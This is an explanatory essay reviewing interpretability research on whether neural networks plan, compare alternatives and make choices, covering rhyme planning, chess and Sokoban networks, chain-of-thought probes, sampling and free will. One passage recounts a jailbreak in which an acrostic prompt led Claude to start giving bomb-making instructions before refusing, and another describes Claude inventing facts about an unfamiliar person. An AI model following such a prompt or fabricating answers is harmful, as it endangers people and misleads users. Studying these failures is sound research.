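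Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models, as did Maar and colleagues, so their disagreement must come partly from their methods. Maar and colleagues count a line as evidence of backward planning if it leads to its rhyme more often than expected by chance. Hanna and Ameisen require the new line to suit the new rhyme better than the old line did. A slight shift in wording towards the rhyme could pass the first test and fail the second. On the available evidence, the rhyme probably somewhat influences the earlier words in these models, but not enough to say that they write the line towards its ending.

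The choice of features can also decide the result. Lindsey and colleagues started from a word Claude had written and worked back to the features that caused it. Jacopin had no tools to do this with his models, so he searched for features that directly promote a rhyming word. Such features are likely to work best just before the word appears, and searching for them could miss a plan stored in another form. His test with copied activations avoids this problem, but he could run it on only one model. He also found that replacing one added feature with another could increase the measured effect from 3.5 times the starting probability to almost 34,000 times, though the new word's probability was still below 1%.

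The strength of the intervention also matters. Maar and colleagues multiplied their average difference by 1.5 in every model, but Jacopin found that the size of that difference varied tenfold across three models. The same multiplier could therefore produce a much stronger intervention in one model than in another.

### Where could a model keep a plan?

One might object that a language model has nowhere to keep a plan, because each forward pass produces one token and the next pass starts with only the text. If Claude settles on "rabbit" at the line break, that decision seems to disappear before Claude has written "His".

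But the line break is still part of the text. The activations there can't depend on later words, so they are the same however the line continues. The software usually saves them instead of recomputing them. At every later word, the model can use attention to access what it stored at the line break, just as someone can write "rabbit" at the top of a page and look up at it while composing the line.

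Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that attend to the last word of the first line and the line break throughout the second line, though they usually affect the output only towards the end. In one couplet, the model had written "And stood for years, enduring" and was about to continue with "every trick", to rhyme with "brick". Steering it towards an "-ain" rhyme at the line break made it favour "sun and rain" instead. When the researchers removed the steering but set the two heads' outputs to what they would have been under it, most of the effect returned. Across four couplets, the heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect.

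Unlike a person revising notes, the model cannot later change what it stored at the line break. If an unexpected word makes "rabbit" impossible, the model has to store a correction at a later position and give it priority over the original. None of the couplet studies tested whether models can do that.

### Could a rhyme cue explain the results?

On a deflationary account, "grab it" makes "rabbit" and "habit" more likely at the end of the next line, and calling this a plan adds nothing. Gemma-2-2B seems to work in roughly this way when it writes "a crunchy habit", and so do the Qwen-3 models when, near the end of the line, they retrieve the rhyme from earlier text. The account also explains why a probe can predict the rhyme at the line break in models that don't use the information there. As Ma and Rui point out, the line break may simply accumulate information from the rhyme word by attending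 to it.

The account explains the Claude experiment less well. If the "green" feature only made "green" more likely, Claude should often have written the word immediately. In Jacopin's small models, the added word usually did come first in the line, but Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant" before "green". The comparison isn't perfect, because Jacopin selected features that promote a word directly, but it illustrates the difference between making a word more likely and writing a line that ends with it.

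Word association probably explains some of the effect, since "green" may also raise the probability of related words such as "meadow". It could explain much of what Maar and colleagues found. Association is a less convincing explanation for "like", which has no special connection with rabbits. Lindsey and colleagues traced the probability of "like" back to the "rabbit" features through features for comparisons. The "an" in "an accountant" is even harder to explain by association, because the article depends on the noun's first sound, not its meaning.

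A defender of the deflationary account could add that the representation of "rabbit" persists until the end of the line and meanwhile favours words that make "rabbit" a sensible ending. That would fit the Claude results, but it also describes backward planning, so the defender would disagree with the functional reading only about the word "plan". The deflationary account would still be a fair objection to the full reading, since none of these experiments tests whether Claude grasps that it is preparing a rhyme.

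### What about the strongest models of 2026?

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and none of these studies examines a leading model of 2026. Most of the leading models are proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on them.

Stronger models seem to plan more. In the Qwen-3 family, both forward and backward planning improved with model size, and Ma and Rui's probes detected more information about the rhyme in larger models. Maar and colleagues also found higher scores in models trained to follow instructions. However, the abilities seem to develop piecemeal. Gemma2 9B uses different attention heads for rhymes and for answers to questions, and Qwen-3 14B prepares for "an accountant" but does little to prepare for a rhyme. Evidence that a model plans couplets is therefore only weak evidence that it plans essays.

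Newer training methods may also strengthen planning. In ordinary next-token training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still continues from the correct "an" in the training text, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest reduces the pressure to plan. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text and developers reward it for the quality, so it has to continue from its own mistakes. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively, but nobody has shown that it makes models plan their rhymes further ahead.

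Many current models can also list rhymes in a chain of thought before they write a poem. A better couplet from one of these models might come from that written planning, so it would not show that the model plans more in its activations. It would be surprising if the strongest models had lost an ability that Claude 3.5 Haiku had in 2024, but these studies don't show how often those models use it or how far ahead they plan.

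## Do neural networks compare alternative plans or set sub-goals?

The couplet experiments looked for one later word and its effect on the words before it. Whether a network compares several plans or sets sub-goals is easier to test in games, where the rules define the moves and the aim. The most detailed evidence comes from two fairly small networks, one that plays chess and one that pushes boxes around a warehouse. Neither is a language model, so they show what neural networks can learn to do but not what Claude or ChatGPT does.

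### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. Without search, it still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It is a transformer, like most language models, but each of its 64 token positions corresponds to a square of the board, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square.

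A network could play well by recognising patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once, without considering what happens next. Jenner and colleagues therefore chose puzzles that are hard to solve this way. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The paper counts these as the first, second and third moves.

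For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the changed board and copied the activations at one square into its run on the original board. When they copied the activations at the destination of the third move (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the activations at the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

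One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Removing this link, one number out of about 1.5 million in the network's attention patterns, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads followed the moves of particular pieces, so a "rook head" could pass on information about what a rook on h4 would attack. When the researchers blocked these heads from using the third move's destination in puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. A probe could also identify that destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

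These results are strong evidence that a later move influences Leela's choice of the present one. But Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play, and they acknowledge that they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines. They also selected puzzles that favour look-ahead, so we can't tell how often Leela relies on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in the same network, so Leela may find a good continuation and still not play it. Leela also processes each position separately, so it doesn't carry a plan from one move to the next.

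### Two lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested alternatives more directly, using 609 puzzles with two lines of play whose first moves were roughly equally good. Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. When Cruz disrupted the activations at the destination square of either line's third move, Leela often became more likely to play the other line's first move. So Leela seems to look ahead along both lines during the same forward pass.

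This is not yet clear evidence that Leela compares the two lines. Its probabilities must add up to one, so anything that makes B less attractive makes A more likely, even if the network assessed each line separately. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified appeared to handle the two lines independently.

However, a comparison can be simple. The enriched night light compared its settings just by selecting the one with the highest score. If Leela's score for each first move reflects how well that line would turn out, selecting the higher score is a comparison in the same sense. It's unclear whether Leela gets these scores by working out the consequences of each line or by recognising arrangements of squares that usually lead to a win. Cruz found that the same head responded to similar arrangements whether they occurred at moves one to three or three to five. Cruz takes this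 as a sign of a general mechanism, but can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play by trial and error. They gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure, but it learned to solve 99% of test levels. Unlike Leela, it keeps its activations from one move to the next, and it repeats its computation several times before each move.

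Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. They found that the network could solve unfamiliar levels, learn from limited data, and do better when it had extra time before its first move. But a network that benefits from extra time might be using it to complete one plan rather than to compare several.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of the same design and found that six extra steps of computation before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. They also trained a probe to read, from the network's internal activity, the direction in which it would next push a box from each square. The probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

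The researchers then altered the stored direction for a box. The network pushed the box in the new direction 49% of the time on average. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box, so the researchers also measured how often at least one alternative direction worked without trapping it. This happened 82.5% of the time. When they forced the network onto a poor route and then stopped intervening, it usually found a better one. The network also sometimes walked in circles, apparently to gain time, and its stored plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times.

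These experiments show that the network forms a plan, follows it in later moves and can revise it. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. In 2024 they found no evidence that the network held several plans at once or assigned values to them, and they concluded with low confidence that it did not search.

### Forming, evaluating and revising a route

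In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to plan, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They studied another network that used Guez and colleagues' design, and used probes to draw its planned routes on the board as it computed them.

The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers made it wait for five steps before moving, its routes became steadily more accurate.

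To test whether the routes controlled behaviour, they designed levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, and tried to make the network take the long one. They added a pattern meaning "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. This worked 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, in levels where the player had to take the long route, and 56% to 81% of the time in levels where a box did. Random patterns of similar strength worked at most 34% of the time.

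These interventions are good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the network appears to notice a problem and change its route. Bush and colleagues also marked the beginning of the long route, so their intervention doesn't show that the network would have found that route by itself.

### How the network selects between routes

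*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the 2024 network works. The network stores its routes in what are effectively maps of the board. In a map for "right", a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. When the researchers repeatedly erased these maps, the network's success rate fell by about 58%, compared with about 11% when they did this to the rest of its memory.

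The network starts by marking squares next to the boxes and targets. It then extends the marks one square at a time, forward from each box and backward from each target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which can spread back along a route and erase it, so that a different route can replace it.

The researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. The network at first represented both routes at similar strength. Within two steps, the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other, because the maps for different directions inhibit each other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" maps, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other separately trained networks.

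This is the clearest case so far of a network that represents alternative plans and selects one. Each plan is a series of steps, and the researchers identified the connections that make the plans compete. The result also overturns the negative 2024 finding, at least on whether the network holds more than one plan at a time.

But the network doesn't seem to calculate how good each route is. Every step slightly reduces its reward, yet the strength of a route in the maps doesn't reflect the route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because the marks from the box and the target meet sooner along it. Similarly, someone could usually pick the shorter of two roads without measuring either by sending a messenger down each and seeing who came back first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this feature of the network to make it take the longer of two routes.

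Whether this counts as comparing plans depends on how strictly we define "comparing". The routes compete, and the resulting route generally suits the goal. However, the enriched night light could rank the same options by a new standard, and nobody has shown that the Sokoban network can do this without further training.

### Sub-goals in Sokoban

The Sokoban network also provides good evidence of sub-goals. When it extends a route backward from a target, it marks squares that a box must reach on the way. These squares matter only because of the target, and if an obstacle blocks the route, the network can erase the marks, as the earlier definition of a sub-goal requires.

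The network can also keep steps in order. Suppose one box has to cross a square going right, and a second box later has to cross the same square going down. The network stores the second box's direction well in advance in a map for the more distant future, and transfers it to a map for the near future only after the first box has passed. A simple habit of pushing boxes towards the nearest target wouldn't require this.

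These findings may not extend to language models. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters, its memory has the same layout as the board, and its training rewarded it for solving puzzles. It can also overwrite a bad route, while a language model can't change activations it has already stored.

### How far ahead does a chain of thought go?

*Unlocking the Future* (2024) was an early attempt to find similar planning in language models. Men, Cao and colleagues gave a model block-stacking problems like the one with blocks A, B and C, and tried to read its upcoming moves from its activations as it solved them. When the model succeeded, they found information about a few of the next moves. This suggests limited foresight along one sequence of moves, but doesn't show that the model considered any other sequence.

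Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked how much of a chain of thought is already present in the activations before the model writes it. They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they trained specifically on their 12 tasks. At each point in the chain of thought, they used probes to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

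One task was to say whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The models counted the digits one by one in writing. Until they had dealt with the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 50%. Immediately afterwards, the probability was 97% for the specially trained model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. In another task, the models had to decide whether two points lay on the same loop, and the answer became readable only after they had traced a complete path or loop.

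On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer near the beginning, but less accurately than the model answered when it had to respond without a chain of thought. Xu and colleagues interpret the early predictions as reflecting a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of planned reasoning.

The probes for upcoming words also predicted only a short way ahead. In the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, but accuracy declined after that. The probes could predict further ahead only in tasks whose written solutions follow a regular pattern, such as counting digits. Even then, the model may not be planning, because once it has written the result for the fourth digit, it is easy to predict that it will soon write about the fifth. The model that prints even numbers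 was predictable in the same way.

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "myopic" planning horizon. Their results for the final answer are weaker evidence for this than they may appear. A person can plan to count the red cars in a car park, row by row, without knowing whether the total will be odd or even. Similarly, if a probe can't predict a model's answer in advance, the model may not have computed it yet, but could still have a plan for doing so. The short horizon for upcoming words is more relevant, though a model could plan the general order of its steps without planning their wording. The study also used only probes and didn't intervene on the supposed plans.

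### False first steps

How far ahead a model plans may also change as it writes. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) suggest that models plan less effectively at first because a prompt written by a person differs from the text that models produce. As a model adds its own words, the text becomes more familiar to it, and its plan should become more stable.

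Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to produce a long list of random guesses at the heights of British adults. At each comma, they used the model's activations to predict the third number after it. The predictions improved as the list grew, and late in the list they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the target numbers for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

This might show that the models increasingly stick to a plan, or that their lists become more predictable. Each model always selected its most likely token, and lists generated this way often fall into repeating patterns. If a model has started to repeat 172, 165, 180, a probe can predict a later number even if the model hasn't planned it. The calculation also used thousands of activations but only 69 lists at each position, which makes a close fit easier to obtain. An intervention could help to separate these explanations,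 but the study didn't include one.

In another experiment, the models had to continue a list of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and its later numbers moved towards the correct value. When Llama instead started from a list it had generated itself, its first number averaged 9.4. This supports the idea that a model can start badly and recover as its own text accumulates. However, the improvement didn't occur for every average, and for Qwen the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The experiment measured only the numbers the models wrote, so the "false first step" could be a poor initial guess rather than a plan the model later abandoned.

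Neither study tested whether a model represents two possible continuations and selects the better one.

### Two words or two plans?

When features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, a model has two candidate words, but these count as two plans only if it also represents something about how it would reach each word or what would follow from it. The Sokoban network does represent alternative plans, because each alternative is a route with several steps. In Claude, researchers didn't find two complete ways of writing the line competing.

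A prompt might describe two routes for delivering a parcel to an island. The northern route crosses a bridge and takes four hours, and the southern route uses a ferry and takes six. The model must answer only "north" or "south" to name the faster one. Both words might be represented inside the model just because both are possible answers. To show that the model weighs two plans, researchers would have to find that, before answering, it links the northern route to the bridge and four hours, and the southern route to the ferry and six hours.

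They could then intervene on the time for the bridge, changing it from four hours to nine. The assessment of the northern route should get worse, the representation of the southern route should stay the same, and the answer should change from "north" to "south". A learned association between "nine" and "south" could produce the same change in the answer. To rule this out, the researchers could repeat the intervention with a prompt that asks for the *slower* route, which should change the answer from "south" to "north".

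The experiment could also test for sub-goals. Suppose drivers need a permit from the town hall to use the bridge, and the model has to name the first stop. If it represents the town hall as a step towards crossing the bridge, switching its choice to the ferry should remove that step, and so should adding to the prompt that the driver already has a permit. No study described so far has shown all this in a language model.

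### Plans that a model writes down

A language model can also write a plan and follow it. Agents often do this. An agent is a system that lets a model use tools, such as a web browser, and returns the results to the model. An agent asked to repair a program might write a list of steps that begins with reproducing the error, then work through the list and revise it when a test fails. If someone deletes a step from the list and the agent then skips it, the list was guiding the agent's behaviour.

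On the functional reading, it is reasonable to say that the agent in such a case has a plan with sub-goals. But the agent consists of the model, the software that runs it and the written notes, so the evidence is about this whole system. The model might compute only one step at a time and depend on the list for the rest, much as a cook can make a complicated meal by following a recipe line by line without holding all of it in mind.

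Xu and colleagues found that models did little better than chance on the digit-counting task when they had to answer immediately, but could solve it by keeping a written count. However, a model may also write a sensible plan and then not follow it. Researchers therefore need to test written plans by changing them, just as they test activations.

### Can language models solve planning problems?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models can't plan by themselves, although they can suggest plans for another program to check. He and his colleagues developed PlanBench, a set of tests that includes block-stacking problems. In some versions, unrelated words replace the names of the actions and objects. The logic stays the same, so a conventional planning program can solve the disguised problems just as easily. Early language models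 failed many of the ordinary problems and nearly all of the disguised ones, which suggests that they relied on familiar wording.

Some of these results no longer hold for later models. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to produce a long chain of thought. It solved about 98% of the ordinary block-stacking problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but did much worse on problems that required longer plans. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-established planning program. GPT-5 solved fewer tasks when they were disguised, but the drop was smaller than in earlier models.

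Language models can therefore now solve some planning problems. They are still sensitive to wording, which supports a weaker version of Kambhampati's criticism, because a system that used only the logical structure of a problem wouldn't be affected by the names in it. But people also find familiar problems easier, so this sensitivity doesn't show that a model isn't planning at all.

We can't tell from the scores whether the planning happens internally. Models such as o1-preview and GPT-5 can test a move in their chain of thought and replace it if it fails. If they solve a problem this way, they are comparing alternatives in writing, and a forward pass may need to contribute only the next step. The early failures don't rule out internal planning either, since a model could look ahead internally and still be wrong about which block was on top.

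## Does a language model choose what it says?

A language model continues a text one token at a time. At each step, the network scores every token in a vocabulary of many thousands, and separate software uses the scores to select one. Selecting a token is different from choosing what to say. A reply such as "I don't know" takes several tokens, and if the model settles on that reply at all, it may do so before the first token.

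### From scores to a word

Suppose a user asks what to drink with breakfast, and the network gives "tea" a score of 2, "coffee" 1 and "water" 0. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the vocabulary contains nothing else. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(score/T) / [sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens]

Here e is about 2.718 and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user controls. At a temperature of 1, the three powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives tea 67%, coffee 24% and water 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by T doubles every score, and the probabilities become 87%, 12% and 2% (they add up to 101% because of rounding). At a temperature of 2, the gaps narrow and water rises to 19%, though the order of the three is the same at every temperature.

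The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.67 gives "tea", one between 0.67 and 0.91 gives "coffee", and anything higher gives "water". If the draw is 0.8, the model writes "coffee", although the network scored "tea" higher. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes several common variations. Greedy decoding skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, so a k of 2 would rule out "water". Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. A threshold of 90% would also rule out "water", because "tea" and "coffee" together reach 91%.

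The random draw is a poor candidate for the model's choice. The random number would have been 0.8 whatever the three tokens were. If the draw were the choice, a model would also stop choosing whenever someone switched to greedy decoding, even though the network would compute exactly the same scores. Keshet reaches the same conclusion, arguing that randomness makes an output harder to predict without making anyone its author.

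The scores are a better candidate, but the fact that several options have scores shows very little by itself. A real network scores its whole vocabulary at every step, so "parliament" gets a score too, and nobody would say that the model had considered parliament as a breakfast drink. It matters how the network arrives at the scores. If the user adds that caffeine makes her ill, "water" should overtake the other two. The network might produce that change through a simple association between "caffeine" and "water", or by representing what each drink contains and comparing them, and the final scores could be identical in both cases.

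Sometimes the random draw settles something important. If a user asks whether to accept a job and the network gives "Yes" 51% and "No" 49%, chance decides the advice. Once "Yes" is in the text, the model will probably go on to give reasons for accepting, though a slightly different random number would have led to reasons for refusing. In other cases, the network might divide its probability between "No" and "Unfortunately", which both begin the same refusal, so chance decides only the wording. Anyone looking for choices should therefore look for commitments that hold whichever word comes first.

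### What a choice requires

Philosophers have worked out conditions for choice mostly in debates about free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) uses "free will" for a fairly modest capacity, the one that courts and economists ordinarily assume people have. He gives three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, pursuing goals on the basis of its beliefs and desires. It must be able to take more than one course of action. And its own states must control what it does.

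The control condition is the most precise. A committee member's intention to vote yes controls whether she raises her arm if she would not have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances. An experimenter can test both parts of this condition in a network by removing an internal state and by adding it.

The first condition involves sensitivity to reasons, because an agent evaluates its options in light of its goals. List sets a low standard for this evaluation, which can be anything from slow deliberation to a fast, instinctive response.

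A model that uses greedy decoding seems to fail the second condition, because its activations leave only one possible next token. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Only "tea" is possible under a description of every activation in the network, but "tea" and "coffee" are both possible if the description is just that an assistant is recommending a breakfast drink. He thinks the same is true of people. The exact state of a diner's brain might determine what she orders, while a description of her as a hungry person with a menu leaves it open.

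This makes alternatives easy to find. If we describe a night light vaguely enough, it too could be on or off at dusk. List therefore adds that we should attribute free will only where treating the system as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat doesn't qualify, and neither does a chess computer, because we can describe it equally well as a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. But if a system is so complex that we can't in practice explain its behaviour without referring to goals and beliefs, he thinks attributing free will to it is as reasonable as attributing it to people.

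On that view, if researchers found a short mechanical explanation of how Claude answers questions, Claude would apparently lose its free will without having changed. List could reply that the discovery would show Claude had never made choices, because he treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, not as its definition. But in that case, some of the current evidence that models make choices is only evidence that we don't understand them well.

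### Free will in Minecraft

List sets out criteria but doesn't try to settle whether any existing system meets them. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the same three conditions and concludes that agents built on language models already have what he calls functional free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the capabilities of today's unmanned aircraft. He argues that understanding and predicting such agents requires assuming that they have free will.

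Voyager is a more useful case than the fictional drone, which can clarify a concept but isn't evidence about what existing systems do. Martela describes agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and execution units, set themselves goals, break the goals down into plans and adjust their tactics in response to feedback. Much of this is what was added to the night light in its enriched version. However, as with the agent that followed a written list of repairs, the evidence is about the whole system, so it leaves open whether the language model chooses anything during a forward pass. The argument from prediction is weaker still, because it applies just as well to AlphaGo's purely reactive policy network.

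Keshet argues that no language model of the current type is an agent in the sense that moral responsibility requires. On this account, a responsible agent treats its actions as its own, can answer for them, and can recognise when it has failed to keep a commitment. Its internal states must also mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet puts language models in the same category. On this view, even a model that writes several solutions and picks the most common one does not understand them as competing reasons.

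This argument is aimed at responsibility, which requires more than choice does. A dog can choose between two bowls of food without being responsible for the choice, and List also holds that free will is not enough for responsibility. The argument does not rule out choice. Keshet infers from the way models are trained that statistical correlations govern their behaviour *rather than* reasons, but people's reasons affect what they write, so a network could learn to respond to reasons because doing so improves its predictions. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of ordinary next-token training but not of the reinforcement learning used on current models, which learn from text they have sampled themselves.

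None of this refutes Keshet on the full reading of "choose", because no experiment has shown that a model regards its output as its own. To test the functional reading, researchers can look for an internal state that controls a decision.

### Deciding whether to answer

Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether it answers a question or declines. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default and leads Claude to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which inhibit the default features and let Claude answer. Claude therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name.

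The researchers then activated the "known answer" features while Claude processed the question about Batkin. Claude replied quite consistently that he plays chess. It did the same when they suppressed the "can't answer" features instead.

This nearly meets the control condition. When a name is unfamiliar, the "known entity" features stay inactive and Claude declines to answer. Activating those features without changing the question makes it answer. The decision is also more general than the choice of any single word, because Claude could word a refusal or an invented career for Batkin in many ways, and the same few features determine which of the two it gives.

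Claude does less well on sensitivity to reasons. A good reason to answer a question is that one knows the answer, but the circuit responds to whether the name is familiar. Claude usually knows something about the people whose names it recognises, but it can also recognise a name, know nothing else about the person, and make something up. Anthropic observed this without any intervention. Its explanation is that "once the model has decided that it needs to answer", it goes on to produce something plausible. Here "decided" refers to one group of features inhibiting another. People make a similar error on quiz shows when they press the buzzer because they recognise the topic, then find that they have no answer.

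By the standard from the night light example, that a system chooses when it represents its options and compares them, this is a very simple kind of choice. A signal either overrides a default or fails to, and nothing in the published circuit represents what would happen if Claude guessed wrongly. Researchers could look for such a representation by telling Claude in one prompt that a wrong guess would be harmless and in another that it would end up in someone's medical records, then measuring how strongly they have to activate the "known answer" features before Claude answers. If the required strength rose with the stakes, the consequences of the answer would have some influence on the decision.

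A state that favours one option also doesn't always determine the output at once. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a prompt got Claude to combine the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and act on the resulting word. Claude began to give instructions for making a bomb. It detected that it should refuse, but features that promote grammar and consistency kept the sentence going, and the refusal came only at the start of the next one. A person who realised halfway through a sentence that she was giving away a secret could stop talking, but Claude apparently couldn't refuse until the sentence ended.

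### Answers that researchers can read in advance

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used decisions about whether to call a tool to test whether models with a long chain of thought make their choices in that chain. In a typical problem, the model receives a request and a list of functions it can call, and has to work out whether any of them would help.

The team trained probes on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using the activations just before the first word of the reasoning. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a case in which the model went on to call a tool above one in which it didn't, so guessing would score 50%. The score was over 90% for both models on both sets of problems. It fell shortly after the reasoning began, then rose to nearly 100% by the end. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more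 than 80% of the time.

To test whether these activations influence the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed the models towards or away from a tool call with the averaging method Maar and colleagues had used for rhymes. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the problems and the direction of the push. Pushing with a pattern taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, the user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only function available was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play songs. When pushed towards a tool call, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

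These results show that something in the activations favours one decision before the model writes any reasoning. It is less certain that the model has already chosen. A probe can succeed only because the outcome is predictable from the prompt. For example, some of the test problems offered no tools, so it was easy to predict that the model wouldn't call one.

The steering has a different limitation. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived their pattern from the moment before the reasoning, but they applied it both while the model was reading the prompt and while it was writing. A reversed decision could therefore reflect a push that continued through hundreds of words. On one set of problems, the strongest push towards a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it wrote out its reasoning and only 29% when it didn't, which fits this explanation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*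 (2026) describes a similar method for yes-or-no questions and includes a control in which the researchers push in a random direction to see whether any disturbance would have changed the answer. But this method also applies the push at every token after the prompt.

A cleaner test would intervene only before the first word of the reasoning. If the decision stayed reversed, the early state would have determined it. If the model reasoned its way back to the original decision, the early state would have been closer to an initial leaning that reasoning can override.

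*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports another way to mistake a signal for a choice. A model mentions several candidate answers as it works through a problem, and a probe that seems to detect the final answer might only be detecting the candidate that the model is about to mention. The researchers replaced the activations from just before the model mentioned one candidate with those from just before it mentioned another. This greatly changed which candidate came next but hardly affected the final answer, which changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

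The result is a reason for caution more than a refutation. As the paper acknowledges, activations immediately before a word must contain whatever the network needs to produce that word, so swapping them unsurprisingly changed the next mention. The model could also have recovered its original answer from the rest of the text. In a separate test, the researchers tried to steer the model towards a different candidate as it wrote its final answer, and failed in all 400 attempts. Since their method couldn't change the answer even there, its failure elsewhere would not be evidence either way, and they treat that part of the study as uninterpretable.

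When a model decides probably depends on the task. In Xu and colleagues' digit-counting task, the models probably had no answer to commit to until they had finished the count. But a model can assess whether a request to play a song calls for a volume control as it reads the prompt. It is reasonable to expect early decisions in tasks like the second, and late ones wherever the model needs the written steps to reach an answer.

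### Are a model's preferences stable?

A person who picks a different drink each day may still be choosing each time. But we explain choices by preferences, and the explanation works better if the preferences last. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for lasting preferences by making language models pick between many pairs of outcomes, then trying to place all the outcomes on a single scale of value, or utility.

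Their method treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ turns the gap between the two into a probability. If A has an average of 1, B has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the expression in brackets is 1, and the model should pick A about 84% of the time. No such scale fits well if the preferences run in circles, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had fewer circular preferences and fitted a single scale better. This is evidence that their answers are not just noise.

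In *Randomness, Not Representation*, however, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural values models express in surveys varied a great deal with the format of the questions. Preferences on one cultural topic were also a poor guide to preferences on others, and instructions to answer from a particular cultural perspective had erratic effects.

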